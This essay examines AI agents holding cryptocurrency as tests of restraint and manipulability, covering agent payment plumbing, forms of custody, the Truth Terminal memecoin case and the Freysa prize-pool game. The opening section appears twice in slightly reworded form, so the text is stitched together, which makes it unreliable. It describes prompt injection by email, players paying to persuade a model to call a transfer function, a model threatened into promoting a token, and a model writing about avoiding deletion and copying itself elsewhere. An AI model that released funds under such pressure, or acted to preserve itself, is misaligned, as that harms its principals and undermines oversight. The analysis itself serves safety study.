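# AI agents holding cryptocurrency and real funds as tests of restraint and manipulability

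## How an AI agent comes to hold money, and what to ask of each case

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it produces can change a file, send an e-mail or make a payment. Since 2024, companies, researchers and hobbyists have given such agents cryptocurrency wallets, prize pools to guard, budgets for purchases and, in a few cases, small shops. People who work on AI safety follow these cases because they worry that an agent might spend or take more money than its owner allowed, and that other people might talk it into handing the money over.

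A headline saying that an AI earned, lost or refused to release money can describe very different arrangements, including some in which the AI could not have moved the money. Most of the work of judging a case is finding out which arrangement it involved.

### One purchase, from instruction to settled payment

Base, a blockchain network launched by the crypto exchange Coinbase, gives developers a very simple example of an agent's purchase, in which a user asks the agent to get the forecast for New York from a paid weather service.

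The request goes first to the model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its input already includes the system prompt, the standing instructions written by the operator (whoever set the agent up). A system prompt might state that the agent does research for a travel firm and may spend five dollars a day. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in the details. Here, the call names a function for paying a web service and includes the service's address and the words "New York". Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, stresses that the model never runs anything on its own. Other software carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation as text. The model reads the result and either makes another call or finishes.

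In this case the other software sends an ordinary web request to the weather service. The service's server replies with its price, the currency it accepts, and code 402, "Payment Required", which has been in the web's technical standard since the 1990s. The agent's wallet prepares and signs a payment, then resends the request with the signature attached. This payment method is called x402. According to Coinbase's *How x402 Works*, the server checks the payment, usually through an outside service, which then submits the transaction to the blockchain and waits for confirmation. Once the payment is confirmed, the server delivers the forecast. The exchange takes seconds, and no human approves it. Prices in this market are tiny. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had agents make such purchases with real funds and recorded prices of one cent for a web search and a fifth of a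 cent for the contents of a page.

The model itself only chose a function and filled in the details. Engineers call the layer between the model and the outside world the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools and has effects beyond itself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. Conversely, when an agent "refuses" a payment, the reason may be code that would have blocked the payment whatever the model wrote.

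### Wallets, tokens, and why payments stay paid

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common. *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), from the two main US market regulators, the SEC and CFTC, defines a crypto asset as any digital representation of value on a cryptographically secured ledger of this kind. Moving the asset requires signing a transaction with a private key, a secret number that gives sole authority over an account. A wallet is software that holds the keys but not the coins, as the SEC's *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors* points out. The coins exist only as entries on the ledger. Anyone who has the key can spend the funds, and nobody can cancel a leaked key the way a bank cancels a card.

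Usually, a wallet company keeps the wallet's key on its own secure machines and the agent only requests transactions, as with Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets*. The operator puts money in and connects the wallet to the agent as a tool, and the agent then "holds" funds without ever having seen the key. An agent could also generate its own key during a conversation, but Base advises against this because the key would then be in the conversation's logs, where any system with access could copy it and irreversibly empty the wallet.

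A company handles each bank transfer or card payment and can sometimes reverse it. No company does this on a public blockchain, so once the network confirms a transfer, the money comes back only if the recipient returns it. Some issuers can freeze their tokens at a given address, which occasionally helps a victim. Chen and colleagues note that an agent can revise its answer after making a payment but can't undo the payment. This permanence is also useful to researchers because the ledger stays open to inspection. It records which address paid which, how much and when, but not whether a model, its operator or a thief caused the signature.

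"Token" is an awkward word here, because in AI it normally means a small unit of text that a model processes. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, keeps it for the financial sense, a crypto asset or another claim on a ledger, and the same goes for what follows. Three kinds of token turn up again and again in the cases, and they make very different evidence:

- A dollar-backed stablecoin is a token whose issuer holds reserves and undertakes to redeem each unit for a dollar. The common one is USDC. A hundred USDC in a wallet is, near enough, a hundred dollars.
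- A memecoin has no business behind it and little or no use. In the SEC's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, which has no legal force, the regulator's staff put its value down mainly to market demand and speculation. Reports usually value a holding by multiplying the number of coins by the last price, and an owner who tried to sell a large holding at once would push that price down. "The AI has a million dollars" may mean this.
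- Tokens on a test network have no market value at all. A test network is a practice copy of a blockchain on which developers try out software. Every step of a transfer works as it does on the live network, so a demonstration can look exactly like a payment when nobody stood to lose anything.

Agents can be given money with or without crypto. Google, Visa and others have launched their own protocols for purchases by agents, as PaymentsJournal reported in *Coinbase Unveils Agentic Wallets to Power Autonomous AI Spending and Investing*. But so many of the cases use crypto for a practical reason, which is that any program that can get a transaction signed can pay on a blockchain without going through a login page. In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, a post for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Papper describes how agents get stuck on login pages made for people and have to fetch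 a human to add a payment method.

### Four forms of custody

From here on, "custody" means the practical power to move the money, whoever is supposed to own it. It comes in four forms.

An agent has the least control over money when a human holds the keys and the model only talks. The model can recommend a trade or ask the public for donations, but a person decides whether to act on what it says. Such a case can show what a model writes about money and how people react, but not whether the model would take money, since it had no means of taking any.

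In other cases, the model can call a function that transfers money, with no person between the call and the payment. The Freysa games of 2024, in which players paid for the chance to persuade a model to release a prize pool, depended on such a function. The question to ask of these cases is whether a request from the model was enough to move the money. The common reassurance that "the AI never had the keys" does little to answer it, because a model can call the function without a private key.

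In a third arrangement, a human approves each payment. Some Anthropic products let users set every type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". When approval is required, the agent's proposals are still good evidence of what it would have done, but the payments are partly the human's doing, to an extent that depends on how carefully the human reviews them. Anthropic concedes that people sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and an approver who clicks yes to everything is in effect letting the model transfer money on its own.

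Wallet companies now sell the fourth form, a budget with a cap. Papper describes agent wallets with an allowance, a list of permitted payees and a maximum transaction size, and says a human can review requests to exceed the limit. At the time of the announcement, customers could reserve a name but not yet pay with it. The reasoning is that an owner worries less about an agent with $10 than about one with $1,000. Circle, which issues USDC, offers daily and monthly limits and tells customers that they "retain custody". In the practical sense used here, that is only partly true, because the agent can move money below the limit without asking anyone.

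Real arrangements often mix these forms, for example with free spending up to twenty dollars and human approval above it. If the wallet software enforces a cap, the agent cannot exceed it, so staying under it is not evidence of restraint, though a log full of rejected attempts would suggest a lack of it. If the cap is only a sentence in the system prompt, the agent could ignore it, so keeping to it counts as evidence. Gong asks designers of agent payments to separate capability from permission, and the same distinction applies to these cases. Capability here means custody of the funds, and permission means the mandate, which sets what the agent may spend, on what, and up to what limit. A case can show good behaviour with money only if the agent is able to spend more than its mandate allows.

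### Restraint and manipulability

Restraint is not spending or acquiring beyond the mandate when the agent has the opportunity and ability to do so. Manipulability is how easily other people or programs can get the agent to part with funds against the interest of its principal, the person or organisation it holds the money for. They may do it openly, with an argument or a false invoice, or through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its principal. Anthropic gives the example of an email in the user's inbox that tells the agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger.

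I think it would be a mistake to put restraint and manipulability on a single scale from untrustworthy to trustworthy.

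## How an AI agent comes to hold money, and what to ask of each case

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it produces can change a file, send an e-mail or make a payment. Since 2024, companies, researchers and hobbyists have given such agents cryptocurrency wallets, prize pools to guard, budgets for purchases and, in a few cases, small shops. People who work on AI safety follow these cases because they worry that an agent might spend or take more than its owner allowed, or that other people might talk it into handing the money over.

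Headlines about an AI earning, losing or refusing to release money can refer to very different arrangements, including some in which the AI had no way to move the money. Most of the work of judging a case is finding out which arrangement it was.

### One purchase, from instruction to settled payment

Base, a blockchain network that the crypto exchange Coinbase launched, gives developers a simple example of an agent making a purchase, in which a user asks the agent to get the forecast for New York from a paid weather service.

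The request goes first to the model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its input also includes the system prompt, the instructions that the operator (whoever set the agent up) wrote before anyone else spoke to the model. A system prompt might state that the agent does research for a travel firm and may spend five dollars a day. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in the details. In this case, the function pays a web service, and the details are the service's address and the words "New York". Anthropic stresses in *How tool use works*, its guide for developers who use its Claude models, that the model never runs anything on its own. Other software carries out the tool call, and the result comes back into the conversation as text. The model then either makes another tool call or finishes.

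In this case the other software sends an ordinary web request to the weather service. The service's server replies with its price, the currency it accepts, and code 402, "Payment Required", which has been in the web's technical standard since the 1990s. The agent's wallet prepares and signs a payment, then sends the request again with the signature attached. This payment method is called x402. According to Coinbase's *How x402 Works*, the server then checks the payment, usually through an outside service that submits the transaction to the blockchain and waits for confirmation, before delivering the forecast. The exchange takes seconds, and no human approves it. Prices in this market are tiny. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had agents make such purchases with real funds and recorded prices of one cent for a web search and a fifth of a cent for the contents of a page.

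The model itself only chose a function and filled in the details. Engineers call the layer between the model and the outside world the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools and has effects beyond itself. Anthropic warns in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. The harness can also make a model look more restrained than it is, because an agent that seems to refuse a payment may have been stopped by code that would have blocked the payment whatever the model wrote.

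### Wallets, tokens, and why payments stay paid

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), from the US market regulators the SEC and CFTC, defines a crypto asset as any digital representation of value that is recorded on such a ledger and secured by cryptography. To move the asset, someone must sign a transaction with a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers from an account. A wallet is software that holds the keys but not the coins, as the SEC's *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors* points out. The coins exist only as entries on the ledger. Whoever has the key can spend the funds, and nobody can cancel a leaked key the way a bank cancels a card.

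An agent could generate its own key during a conversation, but Base advises against it. The key would stay in the conversation's logs, where any system with access could copy it, and a thief could use it to empty the wallet irreversibly. Usually, a wallet company keeps the key on its own secure machines and the agent only requests transactions, as with Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets*. The operator puts money in and connects the wallet to the agent as a tool. The agent then "holds" funds, though the key never appears in its text.

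A company handles each bank transfer or card payment and can sometimes reverse it. No company plays that role on a public blockchain, so once the network confirms a transfer, the money normally comes back only if the recipient returns it. Some token issuers can freeze tokens at a given address, which occasionally helps a victim. Chen and colleagues note that an agent can revise its answer afterwards but cannot undo the payment. The permanent public ledger is useful for studying agents because it records which address paid which, how much and when. It does not show whether a model, its operator or a thief caused the transaction to be signed.

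"Token" is an awkward word here, because in AI it normally means a small unit of text that a model processes. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, keeps it for the financial sense, a crypto asset or another claim on a ledger, and that is the only sense it has below. What kind of token an agent held makes a large difference to what a case is worth as evidence:

- A dollar-backed stablecoin is a token whose issuer holds reserves and undertakes to redeem each unit for a dollar. The common one is USDC. A hundred USDC in a wallet is, near enough, a hundred dollars.
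- A memecoin has no business behind it and little or no use. In the SEC's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, which has no legal force, the regulator's staff put its value down mainly to market demand and speculation. The value of a holding is usually just the number of coins times the last price, and an owner who tried to sell a large holding at once would push that price down. "The AI has a million dollars" may mean this.
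- Tokens on a test network have no market value at all. A test network is a practice copy of a blockchain on which developers try out software. A transfer there works as it does on the live network, so a demonstration can look exactly like a payment when nobody stood to lose anything.

Agents can also be given money without crypto. Google, Visa and others have launched their own protocols for purchases by agents, as PaymentsJournal reported in *Coinbase Unveils Agentic Wallets to Power Autonomous AI Spending and Investing*. But crypto avoids a practical problem that Papper describes in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, a post for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Agents get stuck on login pages made for people and need a human to add a payment method. A blockchain has no login page, and any program that can get a transaction signed can pay.

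### Four forms of custody

Custody here means the practical power to move the money, whoever the nominal owner is. It comes in four forms.

An agent has the least power when a human holds the keys and the model only produces text. The model can recommend a trade or write a public appeal for donations, and a person decides whether to act on it. Such a case can show what a model writes about money and how people react, but not whether the model would take money if it had access.

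In other cases, the model can call a transfer function, with no person between the tool call and the payment. The Freysa games, which began in 2024, depended on a function like this. Players paid for the chance to persuade a model to release a prize pool. A model can call such a function without a private key, so it is little reassurance that the AI never had the keys. The question to ask is whether a request from the model was enough to move the money.

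In a third arrangement, a human approves each payment. Some Anthropic products let users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". When approval is required, the agent's proposals are still good evidence of what it would have done, but the payments are partly the human's doing, to a degree that depends on how closely the human reviews them. Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and if an approver accepts every proposal, the model is in effect making the payments on its own.

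Wallet companies now offer the fourth form, a budget with a cap. Papper describes agent wallets with an allowance, a list of permitted payees and a maximum transaction size, where a human can review a request to go over the limit. At the time of the announcement, customers could reserve a name but not yet pay with it. The reasoning is that an owner worries less about an agent with $10 than about one with $1,000. Circle, which issues USDC, offers daily and monthly limits and tells customers that they "retain custody". That is only half right in practice, because the agent can move money below the limit without asking anyone.

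Real arrangements can mix these forms, for example with free spending up to twenty dollars and human approval above it. If the wallet software enforces a spending cap, the agent cannot exceed it, so staying under it is not evidence of restraint, though a log full of rejected attempts would be evidence against it. If the cap is only a sentence in the system prompt, the agent could ignore it, so keeping to it does count as evidence. Gong asks designers of agent payments to separate capability from permission, and the same distinction is needed when reading these cases. Here capability is custody, and permission is the mandate, meaning what the agent may spend, on what, and up to what limit. An agent can show that it respects the mandate only if its custody allows spending that the mandate forbids.

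### Restraint and manipulability

An agent shows restraint if it doesn't spend or acquire beyond its mandate when it has the opportunity and ability to. Manipulability is how easily other people or programs can get the agent to part with funds against the interest of its principal, the person or organisation it holds the money for. They may do it openly, with an argument or a false invoice, or through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its principal. Anthropic gives the example of an e-mail in the user's inbox containing an order to forward the last ten messages to a stranger.

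Restraint and resistance to manipulation are separate properties, so a single scale of trustworthiness can't capture both. One agent might pay a weather service three times for the same forecast because the service keeps requesting payment, yet never buy anything its user did not order. Another might spot every false invoice but buy a $400 annual subscription unprompted because the forecasts looked better. Checking receipts before each payment would help the first agent but not the second. Chen and colleagues measured something close to the first case. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every task about working within a budget but only 27 percent of those about dishonest sellers. The test's makers also operate the gateway through which the models ran.

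Payments made for different reasons can look the same on the ledger. If an outsider persuades an agent to break its spending limit, that is evidence of manipulability. The term "unsanctioned spending" covers only spending outside the mandate that no outsider induced. A payment within the mandate can also result from a trick, which Gong calls "authorised but manipulated". Other payments result from simple errors, such as an agent misreading a price.

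Project Vend, in which Anthropic had a Claude model run a small snack shop in its San Francisco office in 2025, mainly tested skill with money rather than restraint or manipulability. Anthropic called such a business a "good preliminary test" of AI's ability to manage and acquire economic resources, for both commercial and safety reasons. A model's economic value depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without human intervention, and Anthropic's partner, the evaluation company Andon Labs, had so far tested this only in a simulated vending business. The shop was also simple enough that a model's failure to run it would show that AI was not close to managing ordinary companies. On safety, Anthropic wrote that an AI able to improve itself and earn money without human intervention would be a new kind of actor in economic and political life, and that more autonomous AIs may later have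 reason to acquire resources without oversight.

"Preliminary" seems the right word, because a profitable shop would show that an agent can acquire resources, but not whether it would take them without permission. An unprofitable shop isn't evidence of restraint either, since an agent can lose money through bad pricing and still be willing to take resources it wasn't granted.

### Five questions for each case

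1. Who could move the money? The answer is one of the four forms of custody, or a mixture, and it has to come from how the system worked rather than from whose name was on the wallet.
2. What was the mandate? Without the actual instructions and limits, "overspending" has no clear meaning. Where the operator wrote only something like "use your judgement", an odd purchase may be poor judgement and still be within the mandate.
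3. What opportunity arose? There has to have been a moment when the agent could have gone beyond its mandate, or when someone tried to get money out of it.
4. What did the agent do? Tool calls and ledger entries count for more than the agent's own account, because a model can announce a payment that it never made.
5. How many comparable opportunities were there?

In the weather forecast case, suppose the wallet had a five-dollar cap enforced by software and the agent's mandate was to buy one forecast. The seller then asked for a second payment, and the agent declined. The refusal is evidence about manipulability from a single opportunity, but it provides almost no evidence about restraint.

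The last question matters because a clean record over a few chances may not rule out frequent misuse. Suppose an agent misuses money with probability *p* each time it gets the chance, and that the chances are independent. The probability of seeing no misuse in *n* chances is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that misuses money one time in four would still have a clean record over ten chances about 6 percent of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 chances without misuse. Even 300 may be too few, because the chances may not be independent. For example, 300 runs of one model on nearly the same prompt may all succeed or fail for the same reason. Only real chances to misuse money count towards the 300, so a thousand forecasts bought at the listed price add none if there was nothing to take and nobody was trying to cheat.

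## Establishing who controlled the money: Truth Terminal and other agents that promote tokens

People can easily mistake who controls a wallet that carries an AI's name. The best-known example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on the social network X. Its creator held the keys to the crypto tokens people gave it, but in October 2024 many people took the chatbot to be the first AI millionaire. The Daily Dot attributed the story's spread to a post by an account called AISafetyMemes, which said that the investor Marc Andreessen had sent $50,000 in bitcoin to an AI agent that three months later "spawned" a crypto token worth $150 million. An anonymous person actually launched the token, and people gave the chatbot only a small share of it.

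### From a chatbot experiment to a memecoin

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, created Truth Terminal. The timeline in Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* begins in March 2024 with his website Infinite Backrooms, where two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talked to each other endlessly. Pirate Wires put the number of conversations at 9,000 in a 2025 profile. In one of them, the models made up a mock religion around "goatse", an obscene picture people shared on the early web to shock each other. Ayrey wrote a paper about the religion in April 2024, with Claude as co-author.

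He then wanted a model that would talk to Claude in his place, so he fine-tuned a Llama model from Meta, training it further on a small set of his own conversations with Claude. By mistake, he gave far too much weight to exchanges in which Claude had refused to do something. Pirate Wires describes the result as a teenage, attention-seeking version of Ayrey with a fixation on goatse. The model also produced text about not wanting to be deleted and about getting itself onto other computers.

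Blockworks dates the model's launch to 17 June 2024, and Pirate Wires reports that Ayrey gave it an X account in July. Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm a16z, was among its first few dozen followers, and on 8 July he posted "FREE @truth_terminal". International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* lists the uses for money given in the model's replies: a processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". The replies also mentioned a plan to launch a token. Andreessen called the terms acceptable, asked for a bitcoin address and sent the $50,000.

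By the autumn the model was posting about "Goatseus Maximus", a new species of the meme. It posted that it would keep writing about the species until it came into existence. On 10 October somebody created a memecoin with that name, GOAT for short, on the website pump.fun. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* quotes a post on X in which Ayrey explained that the model "didn't actually make it". The coin's creator had tagged the model's account, and the model then endorsed the coin. Unchained reported that two days after the launch the account posted a wallet address for receiving GOAT. People sent GOAT and many other memecoins whose owners hoped for a mention. GOAT's market capitalisation, the last price multiplied by all the coins in existence, passed $300 million within about a week and, according to Pirate Wires, later reached $1.3 billion.

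The model had posted about a token before Andreessen paid the $50,000 grant, and by Ayrey's account somebody else launched GOAT. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) get the order wrong in *Truth Terminal*, the web page for an episode of their podcast. They say the grant sparked the model's ambition to launch a token, which eventually led to GOAT. Andreessen told the public that he owned no GOAT and had nothing to do with it beyond the grant.

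### Who wrote the posts, who chose them and who held the keys

In an October 2024 statement, which ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reproduces, Ayrey was firm that the model wrote the posts and added that he had not put information into its prompts. This is his own account, and he owned 1.25 million GOAT when he gave it, though he disclosed the holding in the same statement.

People other than Ayrey could also influence the model's input. According to BeInCrypto, Ayrey told followers that the model's spelling got worse the longer it read X in a session, because it began to imitate what it read. So anyone who tagged the account could supply part of the text the model continued from. Blockworks mentions hundreds of opportunists who had been pitching their tokens to the model for months. The Information wrote that the model hyped GOAT without any prompting from Ayrey. That may well be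 right, but the coin's creator had prompted it by tagging the account.

Accounts differ on how much Ayrey filtered the posts. ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000*, which describes the project around the time of the grant, reports that he reviewed the posts and released only some. Blockworks likewise wrote in October that he approved them. DL News described a lighter role, in which he controlled the account and watched it in case he needed to "stop it from saying something racist". He said he had deleted only two posts, both showing the original goatse picture.

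These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a count of deleted posts leaves out drafts that were never posted. In an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey described selecting "branches". A language model can continue the same text in many ways, so an operator can generate several continuations, pick one, and have the model carry on from there. The operator therefore partly controls what the text says, even though the model writes every word. Ayrey also told Pirate Wires that he didn't let Truth Terminal post some material.

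Reports disagree much less about who held the wallet keys. Ayrey confirmed in July 2024 that he had created the bitcoin wallet. In October he said that he managed Truth Terminal's wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity, and that he would leave the holdings alone until that entity had a transparent way of making decisions. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* adds that the model could generate only text and memes, so it could not create tokens or trade.

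In an image caption, Arkham (2024), a blockchain analysis company, described the bot as "creating a wallet and replying with their address". A bitcoin address that its owner can spend from has to be calculated from a private key, so somebody must have run wallet software. But a model can repeat an address from its input without access to the key, so a post containing the address doesn't show whether the model had that access.

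Ayrey later spread control of the wallet among more people. On 27 November 2024, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?*, he was moving the funds to a multisig address, which releases money only when several keyholders sign. He promised no trades before a public statement on who governed the wallet. In January 2025 he announced a foundation to manage the wallets and the project's intellectual property, and CoinGape reported that he had assembled a council of "highly ethical humans" to act as the model's agents and advocates. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reported that the foundation could hire staff and buy computer chips. Ayrey's goal for the year was to make Truth Terminal a "sovereign, independent entity". Pirate Wires describes the foundation more modestly, as letting the AI enter into contracts with help from human custodians.

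Parents can put money in a trust for a child who has no power to spend it. Similarly, a foundation for Truth Terminal could change the wallet's legal owner without giving the model the ability to spend from it. People kept custody throughout, first under Ayrey's sole control and then through the multisig and the foundation, so the case provides no evidence about the model's restraint.

### What the wallet was worth

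The $150 million in the viral post was GOAT's total market capitalisation. Blockworks estimated that Ayrey's and Truth Terminal's wallets together held about 0.3 percent of the supply, and that all of their coins were gifts. Unchained valued the model's GOAT at $1.4 million when one coin cost 70 cents, which implies about two million coins. If those coins and Ayrey's 1.25 million made up 0.3 percent of the supply, the supply was roughly a billion coins and the model's share was about 0.2 percent. At the time of the viral post, two million coins would have been worth about $300,000 at the market price.

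Most of the wallet's paper value soon came from other memecoins. Somebody launched one of these, Fartcoin, after reading Truth Terminal's posts. The table gives published valuations. The last is from CryptoRank, which lists 5.1 billion Fartcoin, although the price and total it gives fit 5.1 million.

| When | Holding | Value at the market price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Bitcoin from Andreessen | $50,000 | International Business Times |
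| Mid-October 2024 | All crypto in the public wallet | over $500,000 | Blockworks |
| Autumn 2024, with GOAT at 70 cents | GOAT | about $1.4 million | Unchained |
| Autumn 2024, same report | Other memecoins | about $8 million | Unchained |
| 23 January 2025 | Fartcoin left after a large sale | about $7.4 million | CryptoRank |

Except for the bitcoin, a seller could not have collected these sums. Many memecoins trade through a pool, a program that holds a stock of the coin and a stock of dollars or another established currency. A common kind of pool sets its price so that the product of the two stocks stays constant. If the pool holds *x* coins and *y* dollars, the price of a coin is *y*/*x*, and someone who sells *s* coins receives *y* × *s*/(*x* + *s*) dollars, ignoring fees. This amount is less than *y* however many coins the seller puts in.

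If a trading pool holds a million coins and $20,000, each coin costs two cents. Suppose the coin's creator then sends 50 million coins to a famous AI's wallet. At two cents each, those coins are worth $1 million, but the wallet's owner would get only about $19,600 by selling them all into the pool. The gift costs the creator very little, since nobody else was going to pay $1 million for the coins, and it may attract buyers who hear that the AI owns some.

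GOAT and Fartcoin had far more buyers than that, so the gap between paper value and proceeds would have been smaller. But many buyers wanted the coins because of their link with Truth Terminal, and a large sale from its own wallet might have frightened them off and lowered the price further than the pool's arithmetic alone would. Ayrey said he left his own GOAT untouched partly because he worried about moving the market.

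The January 2025 sale shows how carefully the holders had to sell. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025), Ayrey and the project's financial committee accepted a private offer from an anonymous buyer, who had to agree not to resell in a way that would affect the price. CryptoRank put the sale at 15 million Fartcoin. At the price two days later, $1.45 per coin, that was worth nearly $22 million, although buyers who accept limits on reselling usually want a discount.

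Part of the fortune was real, since the people in charge converted it into other assets, and ChainCatcher reported that the foundation could afford to hire a team and award grants. But some of the proceeds went straight back into GOAT and became paper value again. Around the same time, CoinGape reported, a large holder exchanged Fartcoin worth $1.2 million for 3.07 million GOAT, or about 39 cents each. At that price, the two million GOAT that Unchained had valued at $1.4 million were worth around $800,000, even if nobody had sold or spent any.

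### Persuasion by a model, or profit from a story

Some people see these events as an early case of a model acquiring resources by persuasion, and parts of the record support that reading. The account posted a request for money, and a wealthy man sent some. The model's posts about Goatseus Maximus inspired a stranger to create a coin. Ayrey told Agnew that the model had persuaded him, through its humour and "stickiness", to take actions on its behalf. Ayrey operated the model and could have switched it off, so his being persuaded is stronger evidence than a passer-by being amused.

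The $50,000 is weaker evidence than it first appears. Andreessen approached the account himself, publicly called for its freedom and joked with it before sending any money. He later described the payment as an unconditional grant to both the model and Ayrey for independent AI research. He said this after GOAT had surged, when he had reason to distance himself from the coin, but it is plausible that a wealthy investor was paying for an experiment that amused him. Blockworks also suspected that Ayrey had nudged the model towards Andreessen, but called this a guess.

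Many of the donors who sent coins wanted publicity and did not need the model to persuade them. Pirate Wires reports that scammers and fans created thousands of memecoins in the model's honour and sent some to its wallet, hoping that the visibility would drive up the price. This worked for Fartcoin, whose market capitalisation reached $2.4 billion in January 2025.

The story itself also moved prices. DL News reported that GOAT doubled in value by the end of the day the viral post appeared, while users who had misread the post told each other that a chatbot had created its own coin. Blockworks wrote that buyers could now justify choosing GOAT over millions of other memecoins because AI agents had spent months making it, a description it called only half true. Anyone who already owned GOAT stood to gain when other people believed in an autonomous AI millionaire. At 70 cents a coin, Ayrey's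 1.25 million GOAT was worth $875,000 on paper. He said he hadn't traded since the hype began, because he knew too much about how the system worked for it to be fair. He also told Agnew that many people were making a lot of money from the output of "a baby".

The second reading fits the money better. The model's text influenced people, and GOAT would probably not have existed without it. But an agent acquires resources in the sense that worries safety researchers only if it ends up able to use them, and Truth Terminal did not. Its posts led people to send money to a wallet that Ayrey controlled. Similarly, a comedian who wrote the same posts for an employer, and whose fans sent gifts to the employer's account, would have shown a talent for attracting money without acquiring any.

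The persuasion reading still has some force as a warning. Truth Terminal is some evidence that a model can attract gifts while a person holds the keys, and a model that could transfer funds itself might attract gifts that it could then spend.

### What its requests for money show

Truth Terminal repeatedly posted that it wanted money. Besides the list it gave Andreessen, it wrote about buying its own data centre and planting forests. In one post, it accepted the idea of making money provided that this fitted its "core goals" of writing poetry, making fart jokes and thinking about goatse. These posts show that the model could write fluent requests for resources and give reasons for them. It is harder to know how often it would have done so without selection.

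If one draft in twenty asks for money and the operator generates twenty drafts before choosing a post, the chance that at least one asks for money is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. An operator who finds these requests funniest and always publishes one when it appears would make almost two-thirds of the public posts about money, even though only a twentieth of the drafts were. An operator who finds them embarrassing could keep them out of the public posts by the same method. To correct for this, a researcher would need the unpublished drafts and some account of how Ayrey chose among them.

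Besides the problem of selection, training also shaped what the model wrote. Ayrey had trained it on a lopsided sample of his own conversations, which produced a provocative character. A line about wanting financial security may be a continuation that suits this character, so it is risky to infer a stable goal from it. That would not make the line harmless, because a model that controls a wallet could also act in character.

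Pirate Wires reports that Truth Terminal later offered repeatedly to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. If its request for $50,000 is evidence of greed, these offers are equally evidence of generosity. The model gave up nothing in either case, because it could not have kept the money or handed it over. A better test would connect the model to a wallet it could spend from and compare what it posts with the transfers it attempts.

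### Judging other agents that promote tokens

An agent without custody of any funds can still move money through what it publishes. A mention from Truth Terminal could raise the price of a coin, so people had a reason to seek one. According to Pirate Wires, the model once posted about a token because somebody had threatened to throw the model into a bathtub with a microwave. This is better evidence of manipulability than anything that happened in the wallet, because an outsider obtained something of value with a silly threat. It does not meet the definition used here, however, because no funds left the wallet. It is also a single anecdote. Hundreds of people were trying, and without a count of failed attempts, it does not show how often such threats worked.

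An assessment of any agent that promotes a token needs to examine who controls its posts separately from who controls its funds. An operator may let a model post freely while keeping every key, or may connect it to a wallet while approving each post by hand. It also helps to find out who created the token and who holds a large share of it, because those people profit from endorsements whether or not the agent can access the proceeds. The public ledger can show that an address sold coins just after a favourable post, and operators sometimes disclose which addresses they control, as Ayrey did with the model's wallet.

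It also matters who wrote a promotion, since a thief can post under a familiar name. Pirate Wires reports that a man in Australia hacked Ayrey and used the access for "rugging", which means promoting a coin, cashing out and leaving the other buyers with the loss. He then gambled the money away in online casinos. Anyone who thought the project had posted those promotions would have blamed a model or its operator for the thief's actions. Stolen access and plain error both recur in the cases of two later crypto agents, Lobstar Wilde and Owockibot.

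Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced the model's dealings with crypto promoters. If the account endorsed fewer coins afterwards, the filter would be the most likely reason, and the model itself might have been just as easy to persuade to endorse a coin as before.

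## Testing whether persuasion can release guarded funds: the Freysa games

In the Freysa games, which began six weeks after GOAT's launch, a model could release money itself, whereas only people could move the money that Truth Terminal's posts attracted. Srikar Varadaraj, founder of the AI company Eternis, created Freysa, according to onchainlu's *Freysa*. Every request for the money came from an outsider, so the games tested whether the model could be manipulated. They offer no evidence about restraint, because nobody looked at whether the model would spend money unprompted.

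### The rules of the first game

The first game opened on 22 November 2024 with a pool of $3,000, according to SourcePulse's *agent*, a summary of the game's public code. Anyone could send the model a message of up to 1,000 characters by paying a fee in ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, over the Base network. If the model approved a transfer in reply, the sender received the whole pool and the game ended.

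The operators published the system prompt, which Starlog's *Freysa* reproduces. It permitted no spending, a clearer mandate than most operators write. The operators told the model to decide whether a user should receive the money, but to agree "under no circumstances". They added that the model would fail if it paid anyone, whatever that person wrote, and that the rule could not change.

The model acted through two functions, approveTransfer and rejectTransfer. Calling approveTransfer released the pool, and Starlog describes no human approval or software filter between the call and the transfer. By early 2025, according to onchainlu, the system kept its private keys in isolated server hardware so that even its creators could not use them, but the model could still request a transfer.

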